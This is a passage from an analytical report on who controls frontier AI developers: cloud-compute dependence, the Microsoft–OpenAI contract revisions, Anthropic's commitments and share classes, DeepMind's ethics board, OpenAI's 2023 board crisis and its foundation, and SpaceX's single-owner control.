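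One company listed the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment first among the reasons for its partnership. At least one sponsor has said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents make this hard to accept as a full explanation. The commitment also gives the sponsor influence that non-voting shares do not, because the developer can't spend the committed money with a competing host.

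Leaving a host also takes engineering work. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them in December 2020. Leaving is harder when software is written for the host's own chips. Software written for Amazon's Trainium chips won't run on Nvidia's, and at the time of the study only Amazon rented out Trainium chips and only Google rented out the chips it designed.

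By late 2026, the sums promised to sponsors had grown too large to be mostly the sponsors' own investment coming back to them. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, about six times the roughly $18 billion that Amazon has invested. Most of that will have to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

A newer circular arrangement involves Broadcom, which supplies the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Anthropic may pay some of its quarterly lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom has also promised to cover part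 of the loss on a separate $63 billion chip purchase if Anthropic stops paying rent, which could cost Broadcom about $43 billion. Broadcom would therefore have a lot to lose if Anthropic slowed down, and Anthropic would owe it more when already in trouble.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract

The balance between a sponsor and a developer can change considerably, as it has in the longest of these partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI. The two companies have published the main terms of several versions of their contract, but not the full text.

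| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion | Extended; $13 billion committed in total by September 2024 | About 27%, valued at roughly $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
| Cloud | Microsoft only | Microsoft only | Microsoft loses the right to make the first offer on new computing; OpenAI buys $250 billion more from it | Any provider, with products normally launching first on Microsoft's cloud |
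| Licence to technology | Only technology before artificial general intelligence | Same limit | Models and products to 2032, including later ones | Models and products to 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that the limit has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Nobody, because the terms no longer depend on it |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's non-profit board decided when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it. This exclusion was meant to let OpenAI decide how to use its most powerful technology. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to reach AGI, but its stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. Without the exclusion, Microsoft could have held commercial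 rights to AGI because of its early investment.

The clause was unusual for an investor to accept, because Microsoft would lose access to the technology just when it became most valuable. Its vague definition of AGI was also a serious weakness. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had one to dispute it, and both could argue in good faith. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a test based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that test more easily, but it doesn't measure danger, and a system can be dangerous long before it is profitable.

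OpenAI (2025) announced that, under its October 2025 contract with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. However, the same contract removed most of what the declaration had protected. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not describe. The remaining effects of verified AGI were mainly commercial. It would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, and it could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

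Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or for its own internal use. Microsoft could therefore have rights to a system that the public had never heard of. With that access, it could in principle notice a danger that OpenAI had missed, but under the announced terms it had no duty to look for one and no way to stop OpenAI's work.

The contract also capped the compute Microsoft could use for its models if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared. The caps were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day, and they applied to Microsoft but not to OpenAI. They were therefore more likely meant to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's work to overtake OpenAI than to serve as a safety measure.

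OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon led to the next change. Microsoft worried that this would break the contract, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and Nadella and Altman negotiated new terms themselves. OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds by then (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so the exclusive arrangement was weakening before the two companies formally ended it.

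According to Microsoft and OpenAI, the April 2026 version of their agreement lets OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped and the payments no longer depend on technological progress. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI models, a share The Decoder puts at 20%. The published list of terms covers models and products but does not mention the confidential research methods.

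With the AGI clause gone, nobody has a contractual reason to ask independent experts whether OpenAI has reached its own threshold. This is a loss for outsiders, because a declaration would have been hard to keep quiet and two rich companies with opposing interests would have examined it closely. The loss is limited because the panel would have started work only after OpenAI declared AGI, and would have judged whether the system was AGI, not whether anyone should run it.

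### Anthropic's many partners

Anthropic has avoided depending on one sponsor by taking money and computing power from several. Each main partner has a different mix of roles.

| Partner | Investment | Computing for Anthropic | Can Anthropic leave? | Rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | Yes |
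| Google | About $23 billion, plus $10 billion at the stock-market listing | At least $114.5 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | Yes |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025, plus part of the listing | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered | Yes |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025, plus $10 billion at the listing | Up to one gigawatt on Nvidia systems | No exit terms reported | Its main business is chips |
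| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Yes |

The commitments and exit terms for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing, as summarised by Tom's Hardware. StartupCafe's Romanian report *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari* describes the November 2025 deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also agreed in that deal to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, six times the most that Microsoft agreed to invest. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft grew by half in less than a year.

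Sources differ on how much Amazon has already invested in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more. Both add up to $33 billion, so the difference is probably a $5 billion instalment that only the Hindustan Times article counts as already paid.

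Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares give them no votes. Amazon was due to hold about 14.7% after the listing and Google about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, and that its ownership is capped at 12%. That cap seems inconsistent with the later figure of 14.7%, so either it changed or it covers something narrower than total ownership. Amazon could reach 23.8% if it exchanged all its notes for shares, according to the Russian outlet Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which cites TechCrunch.

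Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes until the companies sell them, and even then the founders' special share would outvote the buyers. Denying the two companies a vote protects Anthropic from pressure by competitors. It also means that two of its largest and best-informed owners, which together hold more than a quarter of the company, couldn't vote against its management even if they had a good reason to.

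Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more practical influence as sellers. Sales through their clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reports. The three companies take a fee, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. A host that stopped promoting Claude would hurt Anthropic even if it had no vote, board seat or right to interfere in research.

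SpaceX is the oddest partner, because it has reported no stake in Anthropic's success and trains a competing model. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's own filing put its contract with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with capacity in two groups of data centres. The contract has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which the companies expected in December 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure averaged about $3.3 billion a month between July and September. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

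### What the published totals count

Published figures for Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $417 billion to more than $900 billion because they cover different dates and kinds of commitment.

The $417 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, via Hindustan Times, and includes only commitments Anthropic had made since the end of 2025. An earlier Reuters report, carried in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gives a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft of the filing. The total combines deals with six partners: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX's xAI (up to $84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and the chipmaker AMD (about $20 billion). Anthropic owes about 80% of the total, everything except the xAI and AMD deals, even if it doesn't use the computers.

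Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the public filing four weeks later and got $782 billion to $807 billion. Some of the rise came from larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google, but most came from arrangements missing from the earlier total: $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google-designed chips, and deals with the cloud providers Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). The New York Times also put the total at up to $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, which notes that some of the deals are conditional. The total mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so it is a better guide to the scale of Anthropic's plans than to what the company must pay.

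Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in during November. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, gives the total as $895.4 billion, from the 2 November filing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives it as $900.9 billion, from the 10 November filing.

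| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Commitments added since the end of 2025 |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Deals named in the October filing, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | The company's own total of purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, updated on 10 November |

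The last figure is the best one for most purposes, because the company reported it directly and it includes deals mentioned but not described in the October filing. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure, with payments extending to 2045. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of it in the year to September 2027. That is more than a year's revenue at the pace of July to September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

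### Whether several hosts reduce dependence

Having several hosts makes it less likely that one company can shut a developer down. Suppose, as an invented example, that each host has a 5% chance of cutting off supply in any given year, independently of the others. A developer with one host has a 5% chance of losing everything that year. A developer with four equal hosts has a one in 160,000 chance of losing all of them, but an 18.5% chance of losing at least one. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, because adding hosts makes total failure much less likely but partial failure more common.

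Losing some of its compute would hurt Anthropic, which told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute available to it. Anthropic also has to stay on good terms with more companies than OpenAI did in 2020, when OpenAI had to worry about what Microsoft wanted. It has to consider Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Broadcom, whose interests differ from its own and from one another's.

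The hosts are also not fully independent of one another, because Broadcom's leases, the main Google contract and the planned purchases from other providers all involve chips that Google designed. These deals total $401 billion to $426 billion, just over half the value of the deals that Tom's Hardware counted. A flaw in those chips or a delay in making them could affect several suppliers at once. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* valued the October 2025 agreement, for up to a million chips, at tens of billions of dollars, so this reliance has grown very quickly.

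Anthropic has better defences than OpenAI had in 2019. It already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and is due to add AMD's in 2027, so it has done some of the engineering work that would otherwise slow a move to another host. It also leases some equipment directly, so using Google's chips no longer ties it to Google's data centres. But its contracts limit this flexibility. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to a cheaper host, it would still owe Amazon the full $110 billion. It can end its arrangement with SpaceX much more easily, but so can SpaceX.

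Having several hosts has reduced Anthropic's dependence on any one company but increased its dependence on continued growth. The payments due in the year to September 2027 average about $190 million a day, and Anthropic probably owes most of that whether or not it uses the machines. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that misjudging the rate of growth by a year could bankrupt the company. That gives its managers a reason to avoid long delays, whatever they think about safety. They can still delay, and the Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. While demand exceeds supply, the company can use chips from a postponed training run to serve customers, so delaying training costs it less than delaying the sale of a finished model.

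## Who can overrule the people who run the company?

Anthropic's managers have shown that they can delay a model, but oversight is harder when a chief executive refuses to delay one. In an ordinary company, the board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the directors, so control over a frontier developer depends largely on who picks its board. DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to give some of that control to people who would not profit from the technology, but each met resistance from a much richer sponsor.

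### DeepMind and the ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, obtained unusual promises that Google would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

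Google never published the board's membership. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters, with Elon Musk among those present. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a direct competitor. A practical difficulty with such boards is that the outsiders who know enough to judge the work may also want to compete with it.

DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's. They argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, and left ethical review to a council staffed mostly by its own senior executives.

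The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could replace its directors. DeepMind also depended on its parent's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Hassabis and his colleagues could have resigned, which would have hurt Google, but they would have left the models and the computers behind. The ethics agreement was also weak because usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the people with the most reason to enforce this one now worked for Google.

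DeepMind's health business had a working outside check for a while. In 2016 it appointed a panel of public figures who could examine its projects with British hospitals and publish their findings, and the panel issued two annual reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and this move ended the panel without Google having to overrule it.

The remaining checks are internal. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and a council of Google DeepMind managers reviews projects for safety. Those managers answer to Alphabet's executives and board. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholder votes. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-signed the announcement. He may have had good reasons to change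 his mind since 2014, but Google did not need approval from any independent body to drop the pledge.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders never obtained. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the subsidiary that built and sold the models, and the non-profit's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Altman had helped design this arrangement. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

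On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. Microsoft was also ready to hire OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

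| Party | Legal right over the dismissal | Practical leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit board | Could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote | Little, once the staff were ready to leave |
| Microsoft | None | Money, compute, a licence to the technology and jobs for the staff |
| Other investors | None | Could withhold money, including for a planned purchase of employees' shares |
| Employees | None | Could leave together and take their knowledge with them |

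OpenAI's directors reversed their own decision because they would otherwise have controlled a company with few staff left. Nobody used a legal right to overrule them. Microsoft could have continued much of the work with OpenAI's former staff, without a non-profit in charge.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, as well as loyalty to him. OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion, and they had been expecting to sell some of their shares at about that valuation, but his dismissal put the sale at risk. It isn't possible to say how many signed for that reason, because the directors had also given staff almost no explanation for the dismissal, which even employees without shares might have objected to.

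Sutskever testified under oath about the crisis in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He also described talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. His testimony suggests that the directors spent much longer preparing their case against Altman than planning for the reaction to his dismissal.

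The role of safety in Altman's dismissal is still disputed. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board reported in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board that can't rely on what its chief executive says about safety has both a trust problem and a safety problem. But the crisis did not clearly test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because no particular model was at issue.

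### OpenAI's foundation and its conditions

OpenAI kept its non-profit in charge, at least formally, when it reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. It doesn't need a majority of the stock to control the company, because a special class of shares lets it appoint and remove the directors.

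The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities on the public's behalf. Both could have gone to court to block the reorganisation, but they agreed not to object in return for conditions. One of the most important, set out in the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the law for other public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two. The agreement also protects the foundation's special shares from charter changes that would single them out for harm.

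A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can review OpenAI's technology development and stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by the Delaware attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. A later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that he attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information its directors get. Few other outsiders at any developer have this combination of information, standing and power.

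Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the foundation must tell the attorneys general 21 days before it accepts any restriction on its governance rights, and that the attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court over a dispute. The same piece says foundation directors must report to the attorneys general on progress towards the mission twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so four times a year.

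The weakest part of this design is that the foundation, which oversees the company, put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. A director who approves a release for the company would then have to judge, for the foundation, whether that approval was right. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Within a year of the reorganisation, at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to have no seat on the company's board. Two such directors can insist on an explanation, but the others could normally outvote them.

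The foundation also relies on OpenAI for access to models and tools, operational support and employees' time, all of which it gets under the Delaware conditions. This gives it more technical knowledge than most charities could afford, but if it needs the company's staff to explain a danger, it may hear about the danger late or in a softened form.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the non-profit's control “is illusory because there is no evidence” of it ever imposing its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure strengthens Weissman's point. The 2025 conditions might not prevent a repeat. In 2023 the board kept its legal powers, but most of the directors who had used them left. The conditions include a duty to give notice before restricting the foundation's rights, which may not cover pressure on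 individual directors to resign.

The conditions could change. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, and he thought this likely if the structure made it hard to list the company's shares at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would be refusing a very large company with thousands of employees who want to sell shares.

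### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they divided control differently. They kept a conventional board but gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose a growing number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised the company on the design, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees are experts with no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors.

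The trust elected one of five directors in 2023 and now elects four of seven. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can only elect and remove directors, and that the board supervises the chief executive. In practice, the trust would need four directors willing to vote him out, and could replace any of its appointees who refused. A sudden dismissal is less likely than at OpenAI because two groups would have to agree.

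Anthropic divided its shares into five classes when it went public in November 2026.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
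| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Those four could choose the three directors whom the trust does not appoint and win almost any other shareholder vote against everyone else combined. If no position has majority support among the founders, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Public investors could then decide the result, though the founders would also vote their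 own Class A shares.

As founders leave the LLC, the number of people needed for a majority falls, from three of five members to two of three. The Class F share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could in principle direct 50.1% of the general vote. This could last for years, because the share has no fixed end date and Amodei is 43.

The founders' control also depends very little on their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists their holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and other rights. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, counting all shares that the company may still have to issue. This implies about 18 billion shares, of which the founders held just over 9%. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity,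 which would leave them with about 2% between them and the same 50.1% of the vote. A founder could give away 98% and still take part in the arrangement. This lets the founders keep control without keeping a fortune, which removes one reason to chase growth. But it means that they could make a bad decision and lose little money compared with other shareholders.

Other shareholders cannot end the founders' control, but there are several ways to end the trust's. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), until November 2025 one way required 75% of a pool of votes that excluded non-voting shares, such as Amazon's and Google's. A second required majorities among the founders and certain investors. The company's October 2026 filing made the employees' role clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the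 trust if the employees join them.

If that reading is right, the trust depends on the people it is supposed to check. Its directors can win any board vote four to three, but if they used that majority against Amodei, the founders and staff could remove the trust's power. OpenAI's employees had no vote and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have a vote. Timing might still matter, because a board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon and shareholder votes usually take longer.

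KSL reports that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups, and each director will serve for three years. Hostile shareholders would therefore need several annual meetings to replace everyone they could vote on. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then, though he describes it as a good-governance body and doubts that it is an AI safety body. The trust's members in October 2026 were a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. They have plenty of experience judging institutions, but none of them made a career in AI safety, as Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had.

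### One person's control of SpaceX

Musk has more power at SpaceX than the founders have at Anthropic, because he doesn't need anyone's agreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* observes that SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated control in Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among a small group. Such control is possible through supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, often ten. If they carry ten and all other shares carry one, someone whose supervoting shares make up just over one-eleventh of the total can outvote everyone else.

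Supervoting shares usually become ordinary shares when the owner sells them, so an owner who sells enough loses control. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away nearly all their shares and keep control. But four of them could vote against Amodei, and the trust chooses most of the directors. At SpaceX, a director who opposed Musk on the safety of Grok would need Musk's votes to stay on the board.

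SpaceX also took over an AI business, xAI, that had already given up a legal commitment to a public purpose. Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a similar kind of company to Anthropic and OpenAI. It had dropped that status by May 2024, but the change only became widely known in August 2025. The people with the votes can remove a public purpose from a company's charter unless someone else has the power to block the change.

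Having seven people in charge is safer than having one only if they sometimes disagree. An opinion column carried by NDTV argues that Anthropic's founders will probably continue to agree with Amodei, and reports that former employees found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. Each founder was also worth about $20 billion after the listing. The seven have worked together since they left OpenAI, which could mean that they settle their arguments well or that they have few. Even so, a chief executive who has to persuade three colleagues must give them reasons, which Musk does not have to do.

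### Whether guardians do too little or too much

OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees are what Fried and his co-authors call "self-appointed mission guardians". They decide how much profit a company should give up for its mission, and they mostly choose their own successors. The usual objection is that such people will do too little to defend the mission. They gain nothing personally from defending it, and they would have to resist founders, investors and employees, who lose money when the mission is put ahead of profit.

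DeepMind's ethics board is the best evidence for this objection, since it hardly did anything. Doubts about Anthropic's trust concern its founding agreement instead. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the agreement could easily leave the trust without real power, even if nobody intended that. Outsiders could not check because they had not seen the full agreement. The listing has since resolved some of the legal questions, but it is still unclear whether the trustees would use their power against a popular chief executive.

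One reasonable reply is that today's guardians have better tools than DeepMind's did. Google could let an ethics board lapse by not calling a meeting, whereas Anthropic's trust holds a share that elects directors and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release. The other is that successful guardians may leave little public trace, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. This is plausible, but the same argument would excuse any guardian who did nothing. A published case in which the trust or the safety committee had insisted on a costly delay would be much better evidence that these guardians work.

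Fried and his co-authors accept that guardians may do too little, but they think the opposite danger has had too little attention. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, EIN Presswire's summary of their paper, guardians who answer to nobody and have nothing of their own at stake may act rashly, hurt investors and defeat their own mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they thought sales in the occupied Palestinian territories conflicted with their values. Boycotts, lawsuits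 and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, so the directors' decision ended up making the sales they opposed much harder to stop.

The paper argues that OpenAI followed the same pattern. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and directors then lost their seats. Several senior people, including Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

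The argument combines two kinds of harm that matter to different people. Investors care whether guardians cost them money. The public may be happy for investors to lose some if a dangerous model stays off the market. The public has more reason to care whether the guardians defeated their own purpose, and the evidence on that is weaker than it looks. The argument is based on three companies, two of which are counted as failures. Unilever's troubles had other causes too, including a failed bid for another company's consumer-health business in early 2022. Nobody can know what would have happened at OpenAI if Altman had never been removed. Murati is also an awkward example of a safety researcher driven out by the crisis, because she supplied some of the material in Sutskever's memo and then supported Altman's return.

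Both cases can also be read as failures of weak guardians, because another company could continue the activity without their consent. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever found another way to give the Israeli company what it needed. Although OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, Microsoft could hire him and his staff and gain their knowledge. A guardian that controlled the weights and had a reliable second source of compute and a successor ready to take over would have been in a stronger position. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology now runs to 2032, so OpenAI's foundation would still face part of the same problem.

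Fried and his co-authors prefer Anthropic's design because it includes what they call a “kill switch”, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this threat to keep the trustees from overreaching. It probably would, but it could also keep them from acting when they should. If trustees know that a serious confrontation would end the trust, they have a reason to avoid one even when the trust was created for that situation.

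TIME reports that after OpenAI's crisis, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It is hard to satisfy both investors who want to know that the trust won't remove the chief executive and members of the public who want to know that it could. Involving two groups of people, slowing the process and setting a high threshold for ending the trust is a sensible compromise. Nobody will know how well it works until the trustees and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

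### Protection from investors and accountability to the public

Keeping investors out of safety decisions can remove a strong source of pressure. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests and refuse such an offer. They can also delay a profitable model without having to argue that the delay will pay for itself.

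But that protection doesn't require the directors to say no. The people in charge answer to one group fewer, and the public hasn't taken that group's place. Experts quoted in the same article say Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that, since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by an average of about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Shareholders may therefore do well under founder control, but stock returns don't measure harm to other people.

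Founder control also blocks investors when they raise the public's concerns. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes, so they could not have outvoted him. A company without a controlling shareholder might also have ignored them, since many large investors care mainly about returns, but they would have had a chance of persuading a majority.

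Stock-exchange rules normally give boards some independence from management, but Anthropic is exempt from part of them because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance, according to KSL. The audit and pay committees still have only independent directors. The safety and risk committee had two members at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

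Law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, so that a company could not drop the committee when it became inconvenient. Such a law would make the most difference at companies that have no such committee. It would help less at SpaceX, where one shareholder can replace the committee's members.

The public also has very few ways to enforce a company's promise to benefit them. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in its stated purpose. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests properly, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, the threshold was about 24,000 shares. A pension fund could easily meet it, but a person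 who was harmed by a model and owned no shares could not bring this kind of claim.

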